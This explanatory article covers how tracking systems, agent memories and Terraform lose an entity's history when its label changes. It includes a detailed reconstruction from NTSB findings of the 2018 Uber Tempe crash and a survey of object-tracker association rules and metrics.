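# How AI systems lose track of objects, people and tasks when their labels change

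## Identifiers, labels and histories

A system that acts over time has to connect what it observes now with what it recorded earlier about the same thing. A self-driving car must link a shape in the current camera frame to the pedestrian it was following a moment ago. An assistant with a memory must work out that "my manager" in today's message is the Priya mentioned last month. An agent halfway through a long job must still have a record of which job it is doing and on what conditions. Researchers study versions of this problem as data association in tracking, entity resolution in databases and language processing, and object correspondence in the psychology of vision.

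In all of these fields, a system can lose what it has stored about something when it reclassifies or renames it. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had discarded her motion history each time it reclassified her. More recently, an agent working on a user's email lost an instruction when a summary replaced its long working text.

An *entity* is something that persists over time and that a system must follow, such as a pedestrian, user, company or task. An *identifier* is the reference under which the system stores information about one entity, such as a track number, user ID or memory key. A *label* is the class, name, role or description that the system currently assigns to the entity. The entity's *history* is everything the system has recorded about it, including past positions, facts, permissions and instructions. *Relabelling* is a change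 of label while the entity stays the same.

Hospitals routinely keep identifiers, labels and histories separate. The number on a patient's wristband is the identifier, the diagnosis is a label, and the chart is the history. When a doctor changes the diagnosis from flu to pneumonia, staff keep using the same chart.

### From an observation to a decision

Suppose a ferry has a camera system that warns the crew about objects drifting into the ferry's route. The camera records a patch of pixels at some position on the water, and software labels the patch "buoy". The software then chooses an identifier by either matching the patch to an existing record or creating a new one. It uses the identifier to look up the object's history, which it needs because it can't calculate speed from a single position. It then uses the history and the new observation to decide whether to sound a warning.

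The object is a kayak approaching the route at two metres per second. The software corrects its label on the third observation.

| Time | Distance from the route | Label | Record, if position alone decides | Record, if the label must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | buoy | 7 | 7 |
| 1 s | 38 m | buoy | 7 | 7 |
| 2 s | 36 m | kayak | 7 | 8 (new and empty) |

If the software matches objects to records by position alone, record 7 now holds three positions, and the software can calculate that the kayak will reach the route in 18 seconds. If it also requires the labels to match, it opens record 8 for the kayak. That record holds one position and no speed, so the software can no longer forecast when the kayak will reach the route, even though the new label is better than the old one.

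The label caused the error when the software chose the identifier. *H-Mem* (2026), a proposal for agent memory, describes a design of this kind, in which the system first looks for an existing entry with the same name and a compatible entity type, so the type helps determine which entry a new mention is matched to. A label can also cause errors one step later, when the software has found the right record and uses the label to decide which parts of the history count.

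### Split, merge error and reset

A *split* is the error of treating one entity as two, so that the new record starts empty. Record 8 is a split.

A *merge error* is the opposite mistake, in which the system treats two entities as one and gives one of them the other's history. The kayak goes behind a moored barge, a different kayak comes out at the far end, and the software continues record 7 as if they were the same kayak. It then attributes the first kayak's speed and heading to the second.

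In a *reset*, the system keeps the entity's record but stops using its history. The ferry's software might keep the number 7 and store all three positions, while its forecasting routine reads only the positions with the current label. The forecast would then use no more history than it would after a split. An engineer who checked only the identifiers would find nothing wrong, because record 7 is unbroken.

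Philosophers have a precise account of how splitting information about one thing limits what can be inferred from it. Many describe thought about particular things in terms of mental files, each of which collects what a person believes about one thing. Murez and Recanati (2016), in *Mental Files*, cite a rule for reasoning with them. A thinker may conclude from "a is F" and "b is G" that one thing is both F and G only if "a" and "b" belong to the same file. Otherwise the thinker needs a further premise, "a = b". On the ferry, record 7 says that something is approaching at two metres per second, and record 8 says that something is a kayak, presumably with a person in it. The software cannot conclude that a person is approaching until it has the premise that both records describe the same thing.

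Both errors have counterparts in psychiatry. Patients with Capgras syndrome believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, while patients with Fregoli syndrome believe that different strangers are one familiar person in disguise. Murez and Recanati report the philosopher Sam Wilkinson's argument that both syndromes are faults in managing files, with too many files in Capgras and too few in Fregoli.

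Reducing splits tends to increase merge errors, and vice versa. Many systems score how well a new observation fits an old record and continue the record if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the relabelled kayak scores 0.55 against its own record because the label doesn't match, while a different kayak of the same colour scores 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 accepts both, which avoids the split but causes a merge error. A threshold of 0.7 rejects both, which avoids the merge error but causes the split. A threshold of 0.58 causes both errors. No threshold gets both cases right because the wrong kayak scores higher, so the system needs better evidence to change the scores.

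Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, measured this tension in memory for language-model assistants. In the memory they tested, each changeable fact, such as the time of Alex Chen's standup meeting, has a key, and a new value under the same key retires the old one. In a *missed merge*, two versions of a fact are stored under different keys, so both stay active. In a *false merge*, a new value is stored under the wrong key, where it can retire a value that is still correct. Each key stands for a single property of a person or project, so these errors are smaller than losing track of a whole person, but a missed merge resembles a split error and a false merge resembles a merge error.

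When Deng and Sinchaisri introduced missed merges at a rate of 20%, an outdated value reached the model's prompt in 37% of queries. False merges at the same rate caused the current value to be lost in 22.5% of queries. They then let four language models assign the keys. All four produced fewer clean results than a simple rule-based program because they occasionally merged facts that belonged apart. They would still have ranked above the program if scored only on the links they found, since each had a key recall above 0.98 and the program missed more links.

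### Object files

Human vision has the same problem, because eye movements, blinks and obstacles keep interrupting the view. In 1992 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system handles it with *object files*. *Probing the language of perception* (Caulfield, Halberda and Green, 2026) defines an object file as a perceptual representation that keeps referring to one object over time while retaining its current and recent features. Kahneman and his colleagues took their example from the Superman stories: "It's a bird, it's a plane, it's Superman!" The onlookers change their label twice, but they are watching one object throughout and, according to the theory, have one file for it.

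*Object correspondence across brief occlusion* (Hollingworth and Franconeri, 2009) describes how the visual system keeps track of an object through an interruption. The system places a marker on the object's location, and the marker moves with the object. Colour, shape and identity are attached to the marker as the contents of a file. After an interruption, the system checks whether something is where the marked object should be, given its earlier position and motion. If so, it reopens the same file, and only then do the contents become available. Since the label is part of the contents, it does not affect which file opens.

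Kahneman and his colleagues tested this with what psychologists now call the object-reviewing task. Two boxes appear on a screen and a letter flashes in each. The letters vanish, the empty boxes slide to new positions, and a single letter appears in one of them for the participant to name. People typically name the letter faster when it appears in the box that held it before than when it appears in the other box. Murez and Recanati note that the design rules out the letter's place on the screen as the cause, so the advantage must depend on which box the letter appears in. The task therefore uses naming speed to measure whether the visual system has treated the moved box as the same object.

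In another experiment, the letters had different colours, and the boxes jumped in one step to places equally far from both starting points, so motion no longer showed which box was which. A matching colour did not speed up responses, which suggested that the visual system does not use colour to pick the file.

Hollingworth and Franconeri doubted this conclusion. The old boxes had stayed visible for 87 milliseconds after the new ones appeared, a strong sign that the new boxes were different objects, and this may have hidden any effect of colour. Participants could also have remembered the letters as words instead of images. In five experiments designed to avoid sudden jumps, Hollingworth and Franconeri found that continuity of position and continuity of appearance both strongly influenced which object people treated as the same. It would make sense for people to weigh the two differently in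 different situations. A driver following a white, boxy car through fast traffic does well to rely on its looks, but position is the better guide if several such cars are in view. These experiments corrected the 1992 theory on colour and shape, but they did not test whether a change of category name alone can disconnect an object from its file.

Relying on position can also cause errors. In the tunnel effect, a yellow ball disappears behind a screen and a red cup comes out on the other side. If the timing and path fit, viewers see one object that has changed. This habit helps viewers avoid splitting one object into two, but it can also make them merge two objects into one. Ten-month-old infants make this merge error when two different objects appear in turn from either side of a screen. They expect only one object behind it, although other tests show that they notice the difference. Adults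 conclude that there are two because they know that things do not suddenly change kind. A label is therefore useful evidence about identity, and a system that ignored labels altogether would make the same mistake as the infants.

### A renamed server

HashiCorp's program Terraform shows the same failure with no perception involved. Engineers describe servers, databases and networks in text files called the configuration, and Terraform creates or changes the real ones to match. It also keeps a record whose main purpose, according to HashiCorp's *State*, is to tie each real object to an entry in the configuration. In an example from HashiCorp's older documentation, an `aws_instance` entry named `foo` stands for the real server `i-abcd1234`.

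The entity is the running server and the data that has built up on its disk. Terraform identifies it by the address `aws_instance.foo`, which combines a type and a name that somebody chose. Because this identifier is made of labels, Terraform can lose track of the server when a label changes.

Suppose an engineer renames `foo` to `web`. HashiCorp's *Refactoring* explains that Terraform compares its old record with the new configuration by address. The renaming therefore looks the same as removing `foo` and adding an unrelated `web`. By default, Terraform plans to destroy server `i-abcd1234` and create a new one. Moving an entry to another part of the configuration has the same effect, and HashiCorp's *Migrating Resources into a Module in Terraform* warns that this can cause downtime or data loss.

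The remedy is a short note in the configuration:

```
moved {
  from = aws_instance.foo
  to   = aws_instance.web
}
```

Terraform now checks its record for an object at the old address before it plans anything for `web`. If it finds one, it changes the address and proceeds as if the server had always been `web`. The block supplies the missing premise "a = b" from the philosophers' rule.

HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* strongly recommends keeping every block that records a change of address, because some users of a shared configuration may still have the oldest address on record. If someone deletes the block, Terraform will again plan to delete those users' servers. For an entry that has changed names twice, HashiCorp advises a chain of blocks, one for each change. A change of type is harder to record than a change of name because each type has its own data format and only some types allow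 the conversion.

### When the history should go

Terraform's default is correct when the engineer wants a different machine. If someone replaces the entry for an old mail server with one for a new database server, Terraform should destroy the old machine and create an empty new one. Linking the two with a "moved" block would be a merge error.

An identifier can also come to refer to a different entity. Phone companies reassign abandoned numbers to new customers, and an assistant that identifies people by phone number would give the new customer access to the previous customer's messages and permissions. The system should close the old record and open an empty one, even though the number is the same.

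Replacement is hard to tell from relabelling, and how strongly a changed label suggests replacement depends on how often each occurs. Suppose the ferry's software changes its label for the same object once in 20 looks, a real swap brings a different label half the time, and swaps on open water happen once in 1,000 looks. When a label changes there, the odds of a swap are (0.001 × 0.5) to (0.999 × 0.05), or about 1 to 100, so the software should keep the history. Behind the barge, perhaps one time in five, the object that comes out is not the one that went in. A changed label then gives odds of (0.2 × 0.5) to (0.8 × 0.05), or 5 to 2 in favour of a swap, so the software should open a new record if the two possible errors are about equally serious.

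## How reclassification erased a pedestrian's motion history in the 2018 Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 driven by experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck her at 39 mph and killed her. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

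The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away. The software never labelled her a pedestrian and did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before it happened.

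### How the software predicted paths

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their data to detect objects and label each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted where each object would go.

The software used an object's goal and tracking history to predict several possible paths for it, which it updated with each new detection. The goal depended on the object's label, so a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. The tracking history consisted of the places where the software had already detected the object.

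When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. It used only the new label's goal until it had collected more positions under that label. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, gives the example of an object in a traffic lane that the software has just relabelled as a bicycle. The software would predict that the object would move along the lane with the traffic, wherever it had been heading before.

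The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed it to account for jaywalking. It could still use such a person's observed velocity to predict that they would cross the road, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

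After reading press coverage of the investigation, the safety engineer Ladkin (2019) explained in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* that the software never has a reliable trajectory for an object whose label keeps switching back and forth. The software therefore cannot apply a simple rule such as "whatever this is, it is moving and we are going to hit it".

### The last 5.6 seconds

The table below follows the NTSB's published log. The durations in the third column are calculated from the times of the label changes.

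| Seconds before impact | Label | History used in the prediction | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none yet | none | – |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | none; treated as a new object | stationary, outside the car's path | – |
| 4.2 | vehicle | none | stationary, outside the car's path | – |
| 3.9 | vehicle | 0.3 s | along the lane to the car's left | – |
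| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | none after each switch | switches between stationary and along the left lane | – |
| 2.6 | bicycle | none | stationary, outside the car's path | – |
| 2.5 | bicycle | 0.1 s, growing to about 1 s | along the left lane | – |
| 1.5 | other | none | stationary, partly in the car's path | plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | bicycle | none | in the car's own lane | recognises an emergency; holds off braking for one second |
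| 0.2 | bicycle | not stated | in the car's own lane | sounds an alert; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | – | operator takes the wheel |

The software made two kinds of error. The lidar first detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, after the radar had already detected her and estimated her speed. The software treated the lidar detection as a new object with no history and an unknown velocity. This error, a split, arose in association, the step in which a tracker matches new detections to objects it is already following.

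The later label changes look like resets. The NTSB reports that the software kept tracking Herzberg until the crash but stopped using her earlier positions when it generated a new predicted path after a label change. In its analysis, however, the NTSB writes that the software perceived her as a new object at each change of label, which would make every change a split. To repair a split, engineers have to fix how the software links detections, whereas for a reset they only have to make the prediction code use the stored positions.

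Nothing blocked the car's view of Herzberg during these seconds, so a new label was little reason to discard her motion history, as with the kayak on open water. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the sensors had been detecting her for three seconds, but the system used none of the earlier data to predict her path.

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. The software treated her as stationary 1.5 seconds before impact, so it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds, that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

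### Whether the car had room to stop

Uber had limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could build up no faster than 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency and delayed braking for one second. This delay, which Uber called "action suppression", was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It also gave the operator time to take over, although the car gave no alert when the delay began.

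If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only when doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The published figures are enough to estimate a stopping distance under these limits, although the NTSB's report does not include one. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph).

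- While braking builds up, the car travels 20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 = 25.7 m and slows to 15.1 m/s.
- At full braking, it needs another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.3 m to stop.
- The total is about 42 m, or 62 m if the car first travels for one second without braking.

According to the NTSB, the car was 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. The other distances in this table are calculated from the logged speeds.

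| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Room to stop in 42 m? | Room to stop in 62 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 74 m | yes | yes |
| 2.6 | 50 m | yes | no |
| 1.2 | 22 m | no | no |

The longer distance matters only if the one-second delay applies. If the software had predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before impact, it could have stopped the car within its braking limits with about 8 m to spare, and there would have been no emergency to trigger the delay. This was possible until about 2.2 seconds before impact, when 42 m remained. After that, a full stop would have required braking beyond the limits, and the car would have travelled nearly 20 m during the delay.

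Removing the delay alone 1.2 seconds before impact would have achieved little, because braking would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. A person pressing the brake pedal could have stopped the car in roughly half the distance the software needed. Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 22 m from 20 m/s.

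These calculations assume that the car had to stop completely. Slowing down might have been enough to let Herzberg walk clear, in which case the software had somewhat longer to act than estimated.

### Whether the lost history caused the crash

Accounts of the crash differ in how much weight they give the lost history. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) reads the NTSB as claiming that the changing labels cleared Herzberg's tracking history, which led to a wrong prediction and ultimately caused the collision. *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for AI systems, also attributes the failed prediction to the path information lost each time the label changed. The summary in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists repeated misclassification, disabled emergency braking and an inattentive operator,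 but not the lost history.

The NTSB gave three reasons for the failed prediction: the software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it did not use an object's tracking history after its label changed, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. The NTSB did not single out the second reason as the cause of the failed prediction or of the crash.

Herzberg's motion history would probably have helped. She entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. The left lane is 4.1 m wide, so she was walking at about 1.7 m/s. At the 2.2-second deadline, her current label was only 0.4 seconds old, and she had moved about 0.7 m since receiving it. If the software had used every lidar detection since 5.2 seconds, it would have had about 5 m of steady movement towards the car's lane. Projecting that movement forward would have put her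 in front of the car.

The software based its predictions on the goal attached to an object's label as well as the object's motion history. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the "bicycle" label stayed the same and the history grew to about a second, during which Herzberg moved roughly 1.7 m sideways. The software now had some history showing that she was crossing, but it still followed the label's goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. A longer history might have outweighed that goal, but the NTSB's documents do not explain how the software balanced the two.

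Keeping the motion history of "other" objects might have made no difference, since the software treated them as stationary. The correct label would have helped more, but only if the software had kept it. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the crash to argue for testing whether an object's class stays the same over time.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the log is not enough to determine the root cause. It shows that the prediction was wrong, but the fault could lie in the prediction code or in the labels it received. They propose finding the faulty component by rerunning a crash in simulation with one component's output replaced by the correct output. If the crash no longer happens, that component was responsible. They tested the method on a set of real bugs in open-source driving software, and it identified the faulty component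 every time.

To test whether the lost motion history affected the outcome, engineers would replay the crash with the original labels, goals and braking rules, and change only whether the software kept Herzberg's earlier positions. The NTSB's report contains no such test.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph, it had changed the software. According to the NTSB, the new version used all of a tracked object's previous positions to predict its path, even after its label changed. The software still used the goals associated with the current label, but those goals now included crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

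Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed the software to brake hard even when it could only reduce the severity of a collision. Braking could now build up four times as fast, at 20 m/s³. If the 7 m/s² deceleration limit stayed the same, a car traveling at 20 m/s could stop in about 32 m instead of about 42 m. By the same estimate, a car that began braking under the new rules 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph instead of 39 mph, even if its predictions had not improved.

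At the NTSB's request, Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 to assess how the changes would have affected it. In the simulation, the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 m away, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

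This result does not show how much the retained history contributed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the September software included other changes besides those Uber had described. The new version also labelled Herzberg correctly so early that it may never have needed to carry her history from one label to another. A harder test would have made the label keep changing. Software can also handle an uncertain label by considering several possible classes at once, instead of keeping the history.

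### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was visually distracted by her phone. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

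The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. The company had not adequately assessed the risks of its tests or supervised its operators. It had also done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to pay less attention to a system that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to expect jaywalkers, yet its software assigned jaywalkers no goal. The NTSB also found that the crash was partly due to Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and to Arizona's transport department not sufficiently overseeing automated vehicle testing.

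The software's failure and the operator's failure both help explain the crash. Uber relied on an operator because it expected software still in development to make mistakes. The loss of the pedestrian's motion history helps explain why the car needed the operator to intervene, and the operator was too distracted to do so in time.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car had no way to prioritize one system's braking commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision in 17 cases, because the car slowed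 enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's system on.

The NTSB discussed these safeguards again in its advice to the federal road-safety regulator, *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). Its lessons from Tempe concerned backup braking systems, operator attention, and oversight by companies and governments.

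Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as *What's my role?* records. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

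## How object trackers link detections, and what a changed class label does

Most systems that follow several objects at once use *tracking-by-detection*. A detector examines each video frame or laser scan separately and draws a box around every object it finds, with a class label and a confidence score. It doesn't link the car in one frame to the same car in the next. A second program, the tracker, does this by matching new boxes to its *tracks*, or records of objects. This matching is called *association*. A track usually holds an identifier, some recent positions and an estimated speed, and often a numerical description of the object's appearance.

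The software in the Tempe crash split one object's detections into separate tracks. Some trackers make such splits likely because they match a box to a track only if both have the same class label.

### From boxes to tracks

*SimpleTrack* (Pang, Li and Wang, 2021) divides a tracker's work into four parts: cleaning up the detections, predicting motion, associating detections with tracks, and deciding when tracks begin and end.

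Detectors often draw several overlapping boxes around one object, so the software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others. Most detectors delete duplicates only within each class, as Fischer, Huang and colleagues (2022) note in *QDTrack*, so one vehicle can end up with a "car" box and a "truck" box in the same place. Their tracker, QDTrack, also removes duplicates across classes.

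The tracker then predicts where each object should be in the new frame. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its estimated position and speed, and corrects both estimates when a matching detection arrives. If a car has been moving one metre per frame, the filter predicts a position about a metre further on.

Next, the tracker compares every prediction with every new box and enters the results in a cost matrix. A common cost is 1 minus the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The cost is 0 if the boxes coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. Trackers can also base the cost on differences in appearance.

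Suppose a tracker is following two cars and a bus, and the detector finds boxes A, B and C in the new frame.

| | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 (car) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Track 2 (car) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Track 3 (bus) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Picking the lowest-cost remaining pair each time would link Track 3 to C and Track 1 to B, leaving Track 2 with A, for a total cost of 1.45. Linking Track 1 to A, Track 2 to B and Track 3 to C has a total cost of 1.10. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost without trying every combination, although its running time grows with the cube of the number of objects.

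A box that matches no track may be a new object or a false alarm, so trackers commonly open a provisional track and confirm it only after several more matches. A track that matches no box may belong to an object that has left the scene or is briefly hidden. The tracker keeps it for a set number of frames, moving it along its predicted path, and deletes it if it still has no match.

Pang and colleagues examined every identity switch, or change in an object's track number, that their tracker made on Waymo's driving data. Tracks that ended too early caused 95% of the switches for vehicles and 91% for pedestrians. Linking a track to the wrong object caused the rest. Many tracks ended early because the object was partly hidden or had returned few laser points, so the detector's confidence fell below the tracker's threshold and the track went without a match.

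The remedy was to let a low-confidence box continue an existing track if the box fit the track's predicted motion. This cut the rate of identity switches from 0.46% to 0.08% for vehicles and from 0.96% to 0.42% for pedestrians. A rule that matches only within a class can also leave a track without a match, even when the detector has high confidence in the object and has placed the box correctly.

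### A car labelled as a bus for three frames

Matching detections only within a class prevents absurd links, such as a bicycle continuing a lorry's track, and can also save time. *CORT* (Cittadini, De Siena and Buttazzo, 2024) splits the cost matrix by class for use on small onboard computers. With six objects split evenly among three classes, solving a single matrix takes about 6³ = 216 steps, while solving one for each class takes about 3 × 2³ = 24 in total.

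In tests with two cars, two buses and two motorbikes, CORT completed the matching in 1.56 milliseconds, while DeepSORT, an older tracker that uses a single matrix, took 12.51. When all six objects were cars, so that CORT could not split the matching by class, it still took only 1.94 milliseconds against DeepSORT's 11.42. Most of the saving in these tests therefore came from comparing appearance only for objects that CORT could not match by position.

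Suppose the detector labels box B "bus" although it contains the second car. The costs are unchanged, but the tracker may match a track only to a box with the same label. Box A is now the only box labelled "car", and the tracker assigns it to Track 1. It assigns box C to Track 3 as before. Track 2 has no match, although box B is where its car was expected to be, and the tracker starts Track 4 from box B.

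The table follows the second car at ten frames per second. In this example, the tracker confirms a track after three detections and deletes one after five misses in a row.

| Frame | Label | Track 2 (car) | Track 4 (bus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | car | matched, speed known | – |
| 11 | bus | first miss, position predicted | opened with one position and no speed |
| 12 | bus | second miss | two positions, rough speed |
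| 13 | bus | third miss | confirmed |
| 14 | car | matched again, speed still known | first miss |
| 15 to 18 | car | matched | further misses, then deleted |

For three frames, Track 4 receives the car's new positions while Track 2 holds its history. When the label changes back, Track 2 resumes because its prediction is still close to the car. Track 4 does not disappear at once, so if the tracker reports predicted positions as well as matched ones, it will show a bus on top of the car for another four frames.

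If the "bus" label lasted for more than five frames, the tracker would delete Track 2, and the car would get a third track when its correct label returned. Keeping unmatched tracks for longer would help, but their predicted positions would become less reliable over time. If the car braked at 7 m/s² for a second while its track was unmatched, the predicted position would end up 3.5 m ahead of the car, which is most of a car's length. If the label alternated from frame to frame, both tracks would keep receiving matches, so neither would be deleted and each would hold half of the car's history.

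Cittadini and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which the detector misreads a car as a bus and corrects itself three frames later. In their example, a new track is confirmed only after five consecutive detections, so the false bus track is never confirmed. This rule also delays the confirmation of real objects, by half a second at ten frames per second. They use the case to compare the matrix sizes and do not measure how often identities are lost.

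One suggestion is to raise the detector's confidence threshold so that doubtful detections never reach the tracker, which can bridge the gap with its own predictions. This removes the wrong label but also discards a correct position. The results in *SimpleTrack* are evidence against this approach, since even low-confidence boxes helped to maintain tracks.

On the KITTI driving benchmark, CORT made 184 identity switches for cars and DeepSORT made 237, so matching within classes does not always produce more switches. But KITTI scores only cars and people, which detectors should seldom confuse. CORT's result also depended on its appearance comparison, and without it the number of switches rose to 256.

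QDTrack can lose track of objects in real video when their labels change. It compares objects by appearance alone but links them only if their predicted classes match. In one street scene, the detector's label for a pickup switches between "truck" and "car", and the pickup's track number changes with it. QDTrack recovers the old number once the labels agree again. In another scene, a cyclist stays visible but something hides the bicycle, which was the evidence for the label "rider". The label changes to "pedestrian", and QDTrack cannot link the new detection to the earlier one.

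Fischer and colleagues think false and missed detections cause trouble more often than wrong classes do. When they saw a wrong class, it was usually in the same broader category as the right one, such as another kind of vehicle. This makes a strict rule hard to justify, because it treats a change from "car" to "truck" the same as a change from "car" to "pedestrian".

### What trackers gain from ignoring class

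*Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (Li, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the strict rule worsens tracking by comparing several ways of using class information on two video collections. TAO covers more than 800 kinds of object, of which this test used 302, and BDD100K covers eight kinds of road user and vehicle. The scores below, out of 100, measure how consistently the tracker kept each object under one identity.

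| Rule for linking objects | TAO | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted classes must match | 27.4 | 48.9 |
| Class ignored, appearance only | 33.5 | 52.0 |
| Appearance plus learned class similarity | 35.0 | 52.9 |

Dropping the class requirement raised the score by 6.1 points on TAO and 3.1 on BDD100K. The larger gain on TAO makes sense because the trackers' labels were much less reliable there, with classification scores of about 12 to 13 out of 100, compared with about 50 on BDD100K. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as how far apart the labelled frames are, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of label quality. The detectors date from 2022, and one that changed its labels less often would lose less from the class requirement.

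When Li and colleagues ignored the detector's labels, they found that it located rare objects about as well as common ones. Its main weakness was labeling the objects it found. Under the strict rule, those labeling errors split tracks.

Their own tracker, TETer, uses class in a softer way. A neural network converts each detected object into a list of numbers called a *class exemplar*. During training, the network learns to give similar exemplars to objects of the same class and different ones to objects of different classes. To link an object to the next frame, TETer proceeds in three steps:

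1. It compares the object's exemplar with those of all the new detections and keeps the detections whose similarity exceeds 0.5.
2. Among these candidates, it picks the one whose individual appearance matches best, provided that this match also scores above 0.5.
3. It gives the whole track the label that the detector has assigned most often.

Two views of a pickup can therefore have similar exemplars even if the detector labels one "car" and the other "truck". The third step also reverses the usual order, because TETer decides which detections belong to one object before choosing its label by a vote across all of them. On TAO, this vote raised the classification score from 12.1 to 13.2 without changing the association score.

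Li and colleagues also tried treating related class names as similar by replacing each predicted name with a numerical representation from BERT, a language model. This scored 27.8 on TAO, barely above the strict rule. One likely reason is that the method still started from the detector's chosen label. If the detector had called a deer a goat, the tracker compared everything with "goat". The class exemplars, by contrast, come from the image itself and keep visual detail that a single name lacks.

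### Why some class information still helps

TETer did better than a tracker that ignored class completely, even though class labels are unreliable, partly because of the training data available. A network that learns to recognise individual objects needs videos in which people have marked the same object from frame to frame, and such videos contain few examples of rare classes. Collections of still images cover many more classes and can teach a network how a bicycle differs from a car, even though they contain no tracks.

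The appearance-only tracker made some obvious merge errors, linking a bicycle to a car in one video and a car to a pedestrian in another. Class exemplars prevented both errors. A changed class is stronger evidence of a different object when the two classes look nothing alike.

The benefit varied by class. On BDD100K, adding class exemplars raised the association score for trains from 21.4 to 28.1, but lowered it for trucks from 63.2 to 60.1 and for cars from 66.5 to 65.6. Cars make up most of the dataset, so the appearance network already had plenty of examples to learn from. A tracker could also account for the detector's uncertainty by keeping probabilities for several classes instead of one label.

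### How scores hide or reveal the error

Researchers often summarise a tracker's performance in a single score. The common scores give identity errors very different weights, and some can stay the same when a track is split.

*Multiple Object Tracking Accuracy* (MOTA) adds up three kinds of error over all frames:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) ÷ (true objects)

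A true object counts once for every frame in which it appears, but an identity switch counts only in the frame where the ID number changes, however long the new number lasts. The switch count can also mix two different errors. *In Pursuit of Many*, a survey of tracking research by Bashar, Islam and colleagues (2022), defines identity switching to include both merge errors and splits.

*IDF1* measures how long identities last. It pairs each true path with at most one of the tracker's paths, choosing the pairs that agree best overall:

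IDF1 = IDTP ÷ (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

IDTP is the number of the tracker's detections that correctly match true positions under this pairing. IDFN is the number of true positions without a correct match, and IDFP is the number of the tracker's detections without one.

*Higher Order Tracking Accuracy* (HOTA) combines a detection score, DetA, with an association score, AssA. For each correctly located detection, AssA compares the tracker's whole path with the object's true path:

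AssA = average of TPA ÷ (TPA + FNA + FPA)

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

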